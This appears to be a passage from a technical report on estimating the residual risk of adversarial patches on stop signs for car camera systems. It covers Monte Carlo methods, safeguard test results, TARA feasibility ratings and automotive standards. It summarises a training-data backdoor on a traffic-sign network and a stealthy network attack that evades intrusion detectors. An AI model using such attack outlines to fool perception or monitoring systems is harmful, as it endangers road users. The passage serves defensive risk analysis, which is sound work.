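The example uses the basic car, which only displays the sign and has no stored map to supply it. "No correction" therefore means that the driver fails to stop.

| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, attacks per year in the area | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| E, vehicles passing before removal | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| S, system-level success | 1% | 22% | 22 |
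| U, no correction | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| C, collision after an uncorrected failure | 0.1% | 5% | 50 |
| H, collisions per year | 0.0000001 | 1.1 | 11 million |

A manufacturer would ignore a risk at the low end of this range and recall the cars at the high end, so the range does not help it decide what to do. The range is also wider than the inputs justify, because H reaches 1.1 only if all five factors take their highest values at once. If the factors are independent and each has a one-in-ten chance of lying in the top tenth of its range, the chance that all five do is one in 100,000.

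A Monte Carlo run takes this into account by drawing a value for each factor, multiplying the five values, and repeating the process perhaps 100,000 times. Sorting the results shows how often H falls below any given number. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that FAIR, a widely used method for cyber risk, combines the frequency of attacks, the vulnerability of the target and the size of the loss in this way.

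The analyst must choose how likely each value within a range is. For ranges this wide, a common choice is to treat every doubling as equally likely, so that the attempt rate is as likely to lie between 0.01 and 0.02 as between 0.5 and 1. If the factors are also independent, the median of H is about 0.0003, or one collision in 3,000 years. The middle 95% of results lie between one collision in about 200,000 years and one in about 45, a 4,500-fold spread, compared with a factor of 11 million between the extremes.

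The mean is 0.0028, more than eight times the median, because a few high draws contribute most of the total. An insurer with policies in many such areas needs the mean, because a premium based on the median would be far too low.

These results depend on the chosen distributions as well as the ranges. The mean rises to 0.045 if we treat every value between the low and high ends as equally likely, instead of treating every doubling as equally likely. A longer run gives more precise results for a given assumption, but doesn't help determine which assumption is right.

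### Which factor to measure first

When every doubling is equally likely and the factors are independent, each factor contributes to the uncertainty in proportion to the square of the logarithm of its range:

share of uncertainty = [log(high / low)]² / sum of the same term for all five factors

| Factor | Share of uncertainty | Spread of H if this factor were known exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 37% | about 800-fold |
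| Collision after an uncorrected failure | 27% | about 1,300-fold |
| System-level success | 17% | about 2,100-fold |
| Vehicles passing | 9% | about 3,000-fold |
| No correction | 9% | about 3,000-fold |

The attempt rate matters most, but measuring it could take years of records. A road authority may learn more for its effort by measuring the chance of a collision, because drivers run stop signs even without an attack. It can use traffic counts, video of the junction and crash records to estimate how often those drivers hit something.

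A manufacturer should probably start by measuring the success rate, S, for its own cars. The range of 1% to 22% describes an average over several cars and attacks, but a particular patch may work on a particular model nearly every time or never. A few days on a test track could therefore move the estimate of S far outside that range. The manufacturer can also lower S by improving the software, whereas it has little influence on the traffic at the junction.

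### One patch, many identical cars

Because cars of the same model tend to fail together, collisions would cluster. Suppose someone publishes a pattern and people put it up at 50 junctions, each passed by 1,000 cars of the same model. If the attack makes 5% of the cars fail on average, and one failure in 1,000 ends in a collision, the expected number of collisions is 50,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 2.5, whether the cars fail independently or together.

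| | Each car fails independently | The pattern works on every car or on none |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no collision | 8% | 95% |
| Chance of ten or more | about 0.03% | 5% |
| Expected collisions if the pattern works | – | 50 |

Real fleets lie between the two columns because light and viewing angle differ from one approach to the next, and because someone would probably remove the patches before the fiftieth collision. But cars running the same software are closer to the second column, and an insurer who used the first would reserve far too little for a bad year.

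A mixture of car models reduces the clustering. If a pattern works on each model independently with probability *p*, and the models make up shares *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on of the passing cars, then

variance of the share of cars that fail = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (*m*₁² + *m*₂² + …)

The sum in brackets is 1 for a single model and 0.2 for five equally common ones. If three of those five use the same supplier's sign reader, they count as one model with a 60% share, and the sum rises to 0.44. An analyst therefore needs market shares by sign reader and software version, which may be harder to find than shares by brand.

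Breier and Hou make a similar distinction for attacks on car electronics. They require stronger evidence of resistance when a successful attack can spread to other units, for example through a shared key, than when it affects only one car. A patch that works on a whole model seems to count as an attack that spreads, even though each copy of the patch affects only one junction.

The five factors also depend on one another. A published pattern that works raises both the attempt rate and the success rate. If those two factors always moved together, the mean in the Monte Carlo example would double to about 0.0055. An attacker who picks a busy junction with poor visibility raises both exposure and the chance of a collision. If all five factors always moved together, the middle 95% of results would run from 0.00000015 to 0.7 collisions a year, which is close to the range obtained by multiplying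 the extremes. Multiplying the extremes therefore overstates the spread only to the extent that the factors are independent.

### Measuring what safeguards remove

The effect of a safeguard is the share of harmful outcomes it removes:

share removed = 1 − (harm rate with the safeguard / harm rate without it)

Both rates have to come from the same attacks in the same situations. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for OpenPilot in a driving simulator. The simulated car travelled at 50 mph and caught up with a slower vehicle. The tests used two starting distances and six scenarios, such as the vehicle ahead braking suddenly or another one cutting in.

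Chen and colleagues altered the output of the car's perception software directly instead of showing the car a patch, using amounts that earlier studies had reported for successful patches. In one attack, the vehicle ahead seemed 10 to 38 metres further away than it was. In another, a false road curvature steered the car out of its lane. A third attack combined the two. They repeated each case ten times, which gave 360 runs for each set of safeguards, 120 per attack.

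They then added three kinds of safeguard. A simulated driver braked or steered 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible danger. A safety check blocked acceleration and braking commands outside a fixed range. Automatic emergency braking acted when the time to collision became too short, using either the corrupted distance or data from a separate sensor that the attack did not affect.

Every run under attack ended in an accident when no safeguard was active. The table shows the share of accidents prevented.

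| Active safeguards | False distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and safety check | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Emergency braking, corrupted data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking, separate sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver, safety check and braking, corrupted data | 51% | 47% | 50% |
| Driver, safety check and braking, separate sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

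The same braking method prevented all the accidents caused by a false distance when it had its own sensor, but only 19% of them when it used the corrupted data. It also prevented some lane departures, because the car was often speeding towards the vehicle ahead and braking stopped the car before it left the lane.

The 100% figure is less certain than it looks because the 120 runs were ten repetitions of only 12 situations. With no failures in 120 independent runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.5%. Counting the 12 situations instead raises the bound to 22%. Even in the baseline, with no attack, OpenPilot had an accident in 12 of 120 runs, ten of them when the vehicle ahead suddenly braked to a stop.

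Adding safeguards did not always prevent more accidents. Against the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, while the driver with the safety check and emergency braking prevented about half. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to emergency braking overriding the driver, who could have steered. This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because prevention had already fallen to 38% when only the safety check was added, and adding emergency braking raised it again. An analyst therefore has to test the safeguards together instead of multiplying the effects measured for each one.

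Reaction time and road surface mattered too. A driver who reacted within one second prevented 78% of the accidents that false curvature would have caused, and one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. When Chen and colleagues cut road friction by three quarters, as on ice, the driver, the safety check and emergency braking that used corrupted data together prevented 18% of accidents, down from 47%.

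Another safeguard tested was a neural network that took over when its commands differed too much from OpenPilot's. It prevented nearly all forward collisions under the false-distance attack but steered the car out of its lane in 66% of runs. Overall, it prevented only a third of the accidents, even though it received correct sensor data.

The simulated driver failed to prevent 31% to 60% of accidents, which casts doubt on using a U of 1% to 10% for a car that brakes for signs by itself. This evidence does not come from stop signs, and a driver model with fixed rules is a crude substitute for people. If U is 31% to 60%, the median in the Monte Carlo example rises about fourteenfold, to one collision in roughly 220 years.

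### When a second safeguard shares the weakness

For two safeguards in a row,

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Suppose an attack defeats a car's distance control in 10% of cases. If emergency braking failed independently in 10% of cases, both would fail in 1%. But emergency braking that relied on the same false distance failed in 81% of Chen and colleagues' runs. At that rate, both would fail in about 8% of cases, so emergency braking would remove only about a fifth of the risk.

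Two cameras of the same type running the same network are likely to miss the same patched sign. A second network trained on similar images may miss it too, since attacks sometimes transfer between models. A stored map is more independent, but if the maker builds it from customers' camera reports, a patch that stays up long enough could remove the sign from the map as well. Radar can't correct the missed sign, but it may detect a crossing vehicle and trigger the brakes, which lowers C, the chance of a collision.

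Attackers can also look for the gaps in a safeguard. If a map contains 90% of a city's stop signs, it protects 90% of randomly chosen junctions, but an attacker who knows which signs are missing can choose only unprotected ones.

### Bayesian networks and a combined score

A Bayesian network can represent such dependence directly. It is a diagram of events joined by arrows, with a table giving each event's probability for every combination of the events leading to it. Jackson and colleagues note that simpler FAIR-style models often treat their factors as independent or nearly so, and miss these links. They add that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities.

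A small network with invented numbers shows what this adds for the patch. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a pattern works on a given car model. If it does, 90% of the model's cars miss the sign, and otherwise 1% do. Before any observation, the chance that a car misses the sign is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 19%. After one car has missed it, the chance that the pattern works on the model rises to

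0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 96%

and the chance that the next car of that model misses the sign rises to 86%. If the first car had read the sign correctly, the chance for the next one would have fallen to about 3%. The simple product H = A × E × S × U × C has no place for this kind of learning.

Behfarnia and Eslami (2019), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Bayesian Defense Graphs*, applied such a network to fake GPS signals. A defense graph starts from countermeasures instead of the attacker's steps, and the attack succeeds if it gets past them. One countermeasure, a timing check, combines a test of when the signal arrives with a test of the clock. Behfarnia and Eslami assume that these tests detect a fake signal with probabilities of 57% and 34%. A fake signal has a 99.5% chance of passing the timing check if both tests miss it, and a 0.5% to 10% chance if one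 or both detect it. Adding up the four cases gives a 32% chance of getting past the timing check.

In the version based on EVITA's points, the complete graph gives the attack a 5.3% chance of success against one countermeasure, 0.7% against three and less than 0.01% against six. The precision of these figures is misleading. For the signal-arrival test, Behfarnia and Eslami add up ratings for the attacker's expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment, get 7 points out of 12, and use 7/12 as the probability of detection. Nothing connects those points to how often the test detects a fake signal. When the study assumes errors of 10%, the result for six countermeasures rises about seventeenfold, to 0.13%. With the same errors, the attack is more likely to succeed against two countermeasures (8.2%) than against one (5.8%). The graph is useful for representing safeguards that depend on one another,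 but its probabilities should come from tests.

In August 2025, Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, proposed a score for attacks on any machine-learning system. The owner of the system fills in a questionnaire, and the program turns the answers into a feasibility between 0 and 1. It takes success rates from a database of published attacks, giving more weight to studies of similar systems. For digital and physical attacks separately, it calculates

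L = feasibility × success rate

and then combines the two:

score = 10 × [1 − (1 − L for digital) × (1 − L for physical)] × impact

with a maximum of 10. The formula printed for impact gives a lower value when the damage is worse, although the text describes the opposite. The intended formula is presumably 1 minus the printed one.

The database is the least reliable input to the patch's score. If feasibility is 0.8, impact is 0.9 and only the physical attack counts, the score is 3.7 with the 51.6% average success rate from the original papers on hiding signs, but 0.5 with the 6.67% measured on production cars. FRAME also rescales feasibility to give the easiest attack on its list a 1 and the hardest a 0, so adding an attack can change the scores of the others.

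FRAME's most relevant feature for residual risk is that it can recalculate a score after a countermeasure. In one example, retraining a model on adversarial inputs cuts the attack's success rate to 30%, and Shapira and colleagues multiply the original score of 6.0 by 0.3 to get 1.8. But the original score already includes a success rate. If that rate was 60%, the countermeasure has halved it, and the new score should be 3.0. Multiplying by the new rate counts the success rate twice and overstates the countermeasure's effect.

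Three experts rated the accuracy of FRAME's rankings at an average of 9 out of 10 across six systems, which included a malware filter and a satellite controller but no vehicle. The experts saw FRAME's output before rating it, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. FRAME's score can help a company rank threats, but the company can't convert it into collisions per year.

### Can a safety rating include an attacker?

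Car makers assess accidental failures with a separate method, the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) in ISO 26262. Analysts rate the severity of an injury (S1 to S3), the exposure to situations where a failure would be dangerous (E1 to E4), and how hard the danger is to control (C1 to C3). These codes are unrelated to the factors in the formula for H. The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. The standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, and a lower sum requires only ordinary quality management.

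The exposure rating is poorly suited to deliberate attacks. E4 covers situations that occur on almost every drive, and E1 covers those that most drivers meet less than once a year. Approaching a stop sign is E4, but approaching one with an adversarial patch is E1 at most, because even 1,000 encounters a year among 200,000 cars average one per car every 200 years.

The next table assumes a possibly fatal collision (S3). If at least 90% of drivers would stop anyway, the controllability rating is C2. For the car that brakes by itself, fewer than 90% might stop, which would give C3.

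| Situation used for exposure | Car only displays the sign | Car brakes by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Any stop sign, E4 | ASIL C | ASIL D |
| A patched stop sign, E1 | quality management | ASIL A |

The E4 rating applies the method better because exposure describes the traffic situation, which arises by chance, rather than a cause of failure such as the patch. An average over all driving time also works better for rain or darkness than for an attacker, who can choose the worst junction and hour. The likelihood of the attack should therefore stay in the security analysis.

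A high ASIL doesn't show that a component resists attacks. Breier and Hou mention processors certified to ASIL D that failed when researchers deliberately disturbed them. A missed sign may not count as a malfunction, because the camera and software can work as designed. Pavlitska and colleagues note that another standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards.

Pavlitska and colleagues' threat analysis from April 2026 is one half of a workflow that runs the safety and security analyses side by side. Both begin with the same definition of the perception system. The safety analysis then identifies and rates hazards and produces safety goals, while the security analysis identifies and rates threats and produces decisions on how to treat each risk. They applied the workflow to five weaknesses of neural networks.

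| Weakness | Hazard from the safety analysis | Feasibility of related attacks | Security risk | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | missed object in unfamiliar conditions | medium | high | more varied training data, detection of unfamiliar inputs |
| Inefficiency | braking or steering too late | low to medium | low to medium | faster models, or acceptance with monitoring |
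| Lack of explainability | failures that testing does not reveal | medium | medium | logging, tools that explain outputs |
| Implausible outputs | wrong manoeuvre for a false obstacle | low | medium | plausibility checks |
| Lack of robustness | crash or missed object after a crafted input | medium to high | high | robust training, attack detection, checks on training data |

The comparison can reveal a weakness that looks minor in one analysis and serious in the other. Pavlitska and colleagues find that implausible outputs have a relatively low safety impact but are more serious for security, because an attacker can provoke them on purpose. The researchers based their ratings on judgement, not incident data. The ratings also describe the risks before treatment, so an analyst would have to rate each risk again after treatment to obtain residual risk.

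### What rules and standards require

*Automotive Cybersecurity Regulatory Framework* explains that UN Regulation No. 155 sets requirements for the manufacturer's management system and the vehicles. The manufacturer must assess the risks for each vehicle type, treat them proportionately, test whether the measures work, and keep the assessment up to date. The regulation sets no numerical limit for residual risk, so the approval authority must judge whether the treatment is adequate. In the European Union, the UN cybersecurity rules have applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, according to an NCC Group presentation (2025).

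ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is a voluntary specification for AI in production vehicles. It addresses dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs and by hardware and development errors. The manufacturer has to supply evidence for an assurance argument that the whole system is safe. Pavlitska and colleagues report that the specification recommends redundancy and robustness tests, but the manufacturer still has to decide how much residual risk its argument can justify.

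UL 4600, a voluntary American standard, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it doesn't apply to the basic stop-sign example. It lists adversarial weaknesses and requires the developer to justify its safety claims with evidence. The developer chooses the criteria for acceptable risk and must keep checking after release whether the claims still hold.

The EU AI Act contains the most direct wording. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks until they judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Article 15 requires measures against inputs designed to make a model err. These articles do not apply directly to cars approved under the EU's vehicle rules, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components.

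None of the four documents contains a maximum number of collisions per year. An estimate of H can support a manufacturer's case, but a manufacturer can comply without one.

A project by the German Federal Office for Information Security, the supplier ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik came closer to a measurable limit. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) describes 50 proposed requirements. One is that a system must stay within an allowed worst-case error, including under adversarial attack, and it is rated "highly recommended" at every ASIL. The researchers tried this requirement and two others on a traffic sign reader. The federal office's web page *Automated driving as an AI application area* describes the project as a first step towards a technical guideline.

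### Assurance levels and target feasibility

A cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) sets how rigorously a company must do its security work. It doesn't measure how likely an attack is. Lightman (2025), in *Overview of PAS 8475*, explains that a CAL should rest on stable factors rather than on risk, which can change over time. Analysts give each security goal a CAL based on the impact and the attack vector, and the requirements derived from that goal inherit it. A component with several requirements has to meet the highest CAL among them.

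The example in ISO/SAE 21434 has four cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs). For a physical attack, it assigns CAL 1 when the impact is moderate or major and CAL 2 when it is severe. If a patch on a sign counts as physical, security work on the sign reader gets the lowest level available for its impact. The dispute over whether the patch counts as physical therefore affects both the feasibility rating and how much testing a company does.

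The draft of the planned specification ISO/SAE PAS 8475 that Lightman described reduces the four levels to three. Wooderson (2026), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, suggests linking them to how independent the assessor is. CAL 1 would need no assessment. At CAL 2 the assessor could not report to the same direct superior as the developers, and at CAL 3 the assessor would need independent management, resources and release authority. ISO 26262 has the same two degrees of independence for ASIL C and D.

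Targeted attack feasibility (TAF) is the feasibility rating that an attack path should have after the company applies its controls, so it is closer to residual risk than a CAL is. *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) explains that TAF lets a customer tell a supplier how strong the protection should be. In Lightman's example, a customer gives the supplier "TAF 1" without revealing the design of the rest of the system. TAF 1 means that the controls must reduce feasibility to medium.

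A car maker could ask its camera supplier to ensure that the patch attack has low feasibility. If an expert needed up to six months instead of one to find a patch that works against a more robust network, the attack's score would rise from 11 points to 24 and meet the target. The supplier would need test results to show that the search takes that long, and the car maker would still need a success rate to calculate H.

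The final version of ISO/SAE PAS 8475 does not seem to be available yet, although its working group had aimed for early 2026. The German standards institute DIN lists the draft with an edition date of July 2026, and in October Breier and Hou described the specification as under publication. A contract that cites a CAL or TAF should therefore name the draft it uses. As of December 2025, the plan was to include TAF only in an informative annex, which would make it optional even for companies that follow the specification.

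### When to estimate again

An estimate of residual risk holds for one software version, one set of safeguards and one state of public knowledge. For electronic attacks, Breier and Hou reopen a decision when the design or the expected attackers change, when the system gains a new secret or security decision to protect, or when someone publishes an attack on the same family of components. The conditions about design, attackers and published attacks carry over easily to the patched sign.

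| Event | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes a pattern that works on a production car | attempt rate and success rate, together |
| The car gets a new camera or perception software | success rate |
| An update lets the car brake for signs that it used only to display | correction and harm |
| The maker changes the map, the emergency braking or the warnings | correction and harm, with all safeguards active |
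| More brands adopt the same sign reader | exposure and clustering across the fleet |
| Several cars miss the same mapped sign | all factors for that junction, and the success rate for that car model |

The last event needs the fastest response, because even one missed sign can greatly raise the expected failure rate for that car model. Someone should photograph the sign before cleaning or replacing it, since the cause may not be an attack. If none of these events occurs, a yearly review would fit the duty under UN Regulation No. 155 to report monitoring results to the authority at least once a year.

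## Why security ratings of AI components are disputed

Two competent teams can rate the same sign reader differently. Switching between the standard's three example methods changes the feasibility rating of the patched stop sign attack from very low to high. The remaining objections apply even when everyone uses the same method. Some critics want better scales, while others want to replace the ratings with probabilities.

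### What counts as a window of opportunity

Some of the earliest complaints came from a direct supplier to car makers. In *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) described their first months working with ISO/SAE 21434 and the difficulty of rating attack feasibility realistically and consistently. According to Breier and Hou's summary, the attack-potential method gave inconsistent results that often did not reflect reality and depended on the window of opportunity, a factor that analysts understood very differently.

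Suppose, for example, that four analysts rate the attack on the patched stop sign. They agree that an expert (6 points) needs up to a month (4 points) with public knowledge and an ordinary printer (0 points each), and disagree only about the attacker's access to the sign.

| Analyst's view of the access | Window of opportunity | Sum | Feasibility | Risk value if the car brakes by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
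| The sign stands in a public street day and night | unlimited, 0 | 10 | high | 5 |
| The attacker needs a few minutes alone | easy, 1 | 11 | high | 5 |
| The attacker has to wait for a quiet night | moderate, 4 | 14 | medium | 4 |
| The junction is busy and under video surveillance | difficult, 10 | 20 | low | 3 |

Each view is defensible for some junction, and a TARA covers a car that will drive through all of them.

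Greiner and colleagues proposed modified scales. *WOLVES* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaced expert judgement of this factor with a simulation. Its case study has one attacker and one target connected by Bluetooth, on two British motorway routes. Such a simulation can show how long two vehicles stay close enough for an attack, which is better than choosing between "easy" and "moderate" by intuition. For the stop sign, an analyst could film some junctions and count the minutes when nobody is in sight.

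Someone would still have to decide how many quiet minutes count as "easy". Kamtam and colleagues also describe the window as an indicator of how likely an attack is. Being within Bluetooth range of another car for a minute gives an attacker the chance to act, but it does not show that either driver wants to attack.

### Simpler scales and agreement between raters

Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025) found in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that six of the seven TARA steps they examined depend on expert opinion. They score each feasibility factor from 0 to 3 instead of using the standard's uneven points, and add the car's level of automation as a sixth factor. They also introduce an objectivity index, which averages four values between 0 and 1 for the experts' certainty, peer review, use of measuring tools and impartiality.

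The experts assign these values themselves, so an overconfident team can get a high index. The index could also distort priorities, because Benyahya and colleagues plot it alongside impact and feasibility and give the highest priority to threats that score high on all three. A threat that experts feel unsure about, as many would about adversarial patches, therefore moves down the list, even though uncertainty is a good reason to test it.

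HEAVENS, an older method for rating threats to vehicles, uses another scale from 0 to 3 and leaves out elapsed time. Röttgermann and colleagues compared it with the standard's points for all 256 combinations of the other four factors. The two methods gave the same feasibility rating in 189 combinations (74%) and never differed by more than one level. HEAVENS gave a higher rating in 55 combinations and a lower one in 12.

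This agreement is partly a result of how the comparison was designed. To make the comparison possible, Röttgermann and colleagues set the points for elapsed time to half the sum of the other four factors, so both methods used the same four judgements. The comparison also applied two scales to the same answers, rather than comparing answers from two people. Röttgermann and colleagues expect experts to give different answers, and note that a counting system cannot remove this variation.

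According to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, rating a whole tree of possible attacks directly is often unreliable, so splitting the task into single steps may help. Analysts can also look ratings up. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) derives feasibility from the attack likelihood and required skill listed in CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns. This gave a risk value of 3 for a Bluetooth spoofing attack, compared with 4 in the standard's example. For a denial-of-service attack, both methods gave 2. Two analysts who look up the same entry will agree, but the entry is the same for every car, so a camera that resisted every adversarial patch would get the same rating as one that failed.

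Direct measurements of agreement between assessors come from neighbouring fields. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used a written rubric to score the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%, exact 95% interval 41% to 77%) and were within one level in 29. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 with disagreements weighted in proportion to their size. One recurring cause of disagreement was that some controls were documented but not enforced by any automatic check, so one assessor could give credit for the intention while the other scored the practice.

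The paper argues that one-level differences in feasibility ratings have little effect on the final results, but that depends on how a company uses the ratings. For a severe impact, each step in feasibility changes the risk value in the standard's example matrix by one. But if the company acts only on values of 3 or higher, only the step between very low and low changes its decision. If two analysts disagreed between medium and high, both would ask for a safeguard, though the disagreement would affect the order of the work.

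Agreement can be much better. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), which analyses a protocol for payments by AI agents, eight people from universities and industry rated threats with a fixed rubric. In 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%), they chose the same severity band as the original rater. They had completed two practice examples, and the questionnaire specified which system design to assume for each threat. The equivalent for the stop sign would be to specify the junction, the attacker and the software version before scoring. But the questionnaire used the design with the highest severity for each threat, which may have put many threats in the same band and made agreement easier.

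Pooling opinions is another remedy. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 experts ranked the same set of attack vectors. Individual rankings varied widely and some groups agreed much better than others, but combining the rankings gave a more consistent result. Averaging cancels errors that differ between experts, but not errors they share. If all 39 wrongly assumed that a patch requires confidential knowledge of the car's model, their average would still be 7 points too high.

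None of these studies measured how well car security analysts agree when rating an adversarial patch. Their results suggest that a precise description of the case improves agreement more than a new set of numbers does. The studies also measured only consistency, and raters who agree may all be wrong about the camera.

### Whether effort fits into one number

Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure an attacker's effort instead of estimating it. They trained a small network on German traffic signs and attacked it with a backdoor, altering half of the training images so that the network would learn to give a wrong label when it detected a trigger pattern. They concluded that no single value could represent the effort, and reported four results separately:

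| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attack steps | 21 (10 for knowledge, 6 for the goal, 5 for targeting particular labels) |
| Time | 1,037 seconds, or about 17 minutes |
| Computing resources | 9% of the processor and 8,138 MB of graphics memory |
| Extent of damage | 4.62 |

The damage value should be the sum of four performance measures, each subtracted from 1. After the attack, accuracy was 0.06, average precision 0.02, average recall 0.02 and the F1 score 0.01, so the sum is

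(1 − 0.06) + (1 − 0.02) + (1 − 0.02) + (1 − 0.01) = 3.89

The four numbers cannot add up to 4.62, because none of them can exceed 1. The comparison value for the network trained on clean data is also wrong. Schröder and Breier give it as 0.1, but their own figures add up to 0.22.

Even the corrected sum adds little information to the accuracy alone. All four measures come from the same predictions, and the F1 score is calculated from precision and recall, so the sum counts one failure several times. Dividing 3.89 by four gives 0.97, while the accuracy alone is 0.94. Neither number reflects the difference between misreading a stop sign as a speed limit and misreading a limit of 70 as 80, though the consequences on the road are very different.

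The effort values have a similar problem. The count of 21 steps gives equal weight to choosing a trigger and training a substitute network, although the first may take minutes and the second days. The 17 minutes are computing time on a home computer. The hardest part of such an attack on a car maker would be getting altered images into half of its training data, and none of the four values measures that. Schröder and Breier still classify the risk as critical, but acknowledge that they lack the comparable data needed to present it plausibly.

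Their main conclusion is better supported than their numbers. Adding different kinds of effort requires weighting them against each other, and the right weights differ between attackers. For example, two experts might each want to hide a stop sign. One rents a test car, which counts as specialised equipment, and finishes within a month, for a score of 15 and medium feasibility. The other uses only public software and takes five months, for a score of 24 and low feasibility. A student with plenty of time and no money would find the second route easier, but the standard always gives the first route the lower score, which rates it as easier.

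The argument for a single number is that a manufacturer with hundreds of attack paths has to rank them. It can rank some pairs without a sum, because one path is easier than the other on some of the five scores and harder on none. For other pairs, the order depends on how the scores are weighted, and a TARA that lists all five beside the sum lets a reader check whether a different attacker would reverse the order.

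### Finding an attack and repeating it

Publishing an attack method reduces the time and skill the next attacker needs, so a rating can become outdated without any change to the car. Smart-card certification deals with this by rating identification, the effort of creating the attack and showing that it works, separately from exploitation, the effort of repeating it on another card once the method is known. Breier and Hou point out that ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction.

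Their own ratings show how much it matters. These scores are for attacks on car electronics by someone with unlimited access to the part.

| Attack | First attacker | Someone who repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading memory through an open debug port | 4, high | 3, high |
| Disturbing the supply voltage to get past an access check | 14, medium | 8, high |
| Recovering a key from power consumption | 14, medium | 8, high |
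| Disturbing a software check with an electromagnetic pulse | 27, very low | 11, high |

The open port's score barely changes because there was little to discover. The electromagnetic attack's score falls by 16 points. The medium and low feasibility bands are only six and five points wide, so a change of this size can move an attack past both.

The contrast could be even larger for a patch. An attack scores 28 if an expert (6) rents a car (4), spends up to six months (17) searching for a pattern that hides stop signs from it, and needs a few minutes at the sign (1). Another attacker who prints the finished pattern scores 1. An analyst who records only the first score would have to change the rating from very low to high on the day somebody posts the file, while recording only the second would ignore the protection that the car has until then.

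Breier and Hou cautiously advise rating the attacker who repeats a known method, unless evidence shows that each new unit requires a fresh search. Applying this advice to every attack could give most paths a high rating and make the ranking less useful. With separate ratings for identifying an attack and repeating it, a manufacturer could see which paths depend on nobody having published a method, and monitor those. If a software update defeated a known pattern, the identification rating would become relevant again, because someone would have to find a new pattern.

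AI tools can lower the first score before anyone publishes a pattern. Time and expertise account for 23 of the expert's 28 points. If AI tools let a proficient person (3 points) find the pattern within a month (4 points), the score would fall to 12 and the rating would rise from very low to high. In 2025, imitation signs made with an image generator fooled two production cars, and each sign took 27 minutes to design. A manufacturer can check its own assumptions about time and expertise by giving a proficient engineer current AI tools, a test car and a month.

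### Attacks that set off alarms

None of the five attack-potential factors covers whether the car would detect the attack. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) rated a new attack alongside several older ones to find out how this omission affects risk values. Their attack targets the in-vehicle network rather than the camera, so it is evidence about ratings but not about patches.

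In one simulation, a lane-keeping system steered a small electric car at 20 km/h. The attacker altered one message, the car's measured distance from the lane centre, by an amount small enough to look normal, so the steering corrected an error that did not exist. The car moved 1.25 metres from its intended path, beyond the 0.9 metres to the lane edge, and spent 9.2 of the 9.6 seconds under attack outside its lane. Five learned intrusion detectors and two simpler monitors checked the data, most of them set to give false alarms on 1% of normal samples.

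The next table compares this attack with a version that uses the car's confidential design data, and with four cruder attacks. The alarm rate is for the most sensitive monitor.

| Attack | Points | Feasibility | Alarm rate | Risk value | With detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealthy, using recorded traffic only | 8 | high | 2.4% | 5 | 4.91 |
| Stealthy, using confidential design data | 21 | low | 2.2% | 3 | 2.96 |
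| Replaying old measurements | 8 | high | 79% | 5 | 1.83 |
| Freezing the measurement | 1 | high | 66% | 5 | 2.35 |
| Sending random values | 1 | high | 99.9% | 5 | 1.01 |
| Withholding the measurement | 1 | high | 100% | 5 | 1.00 |

The stealthy attack and the replay attack get identical scores on all five factors and the same risk value of 5, even though the stealthy attack set off almost no alarms and the replay attack set them off most of the time.

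The two stealthy versions show how much a rating depends on what the analyst assumes the attacker needs to know. They moved the car equally far and were equally hard to detect. Working from recorded traffic instead of design data lowers the score by 7 points for knowledge, 3 for expertise and 3 for time, and this 13-point drop raises the feasibility from low to high. An analyst who knew only the version that needs design data would have rated the threat too low. The same could happen with patches if an analyst assumes that the attacker needs the car's own model.

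The last column uses a formula that ud din and Ahmed propose:

risk with detection = 1 + impact × feasibility × (1 − highest alarm rate)

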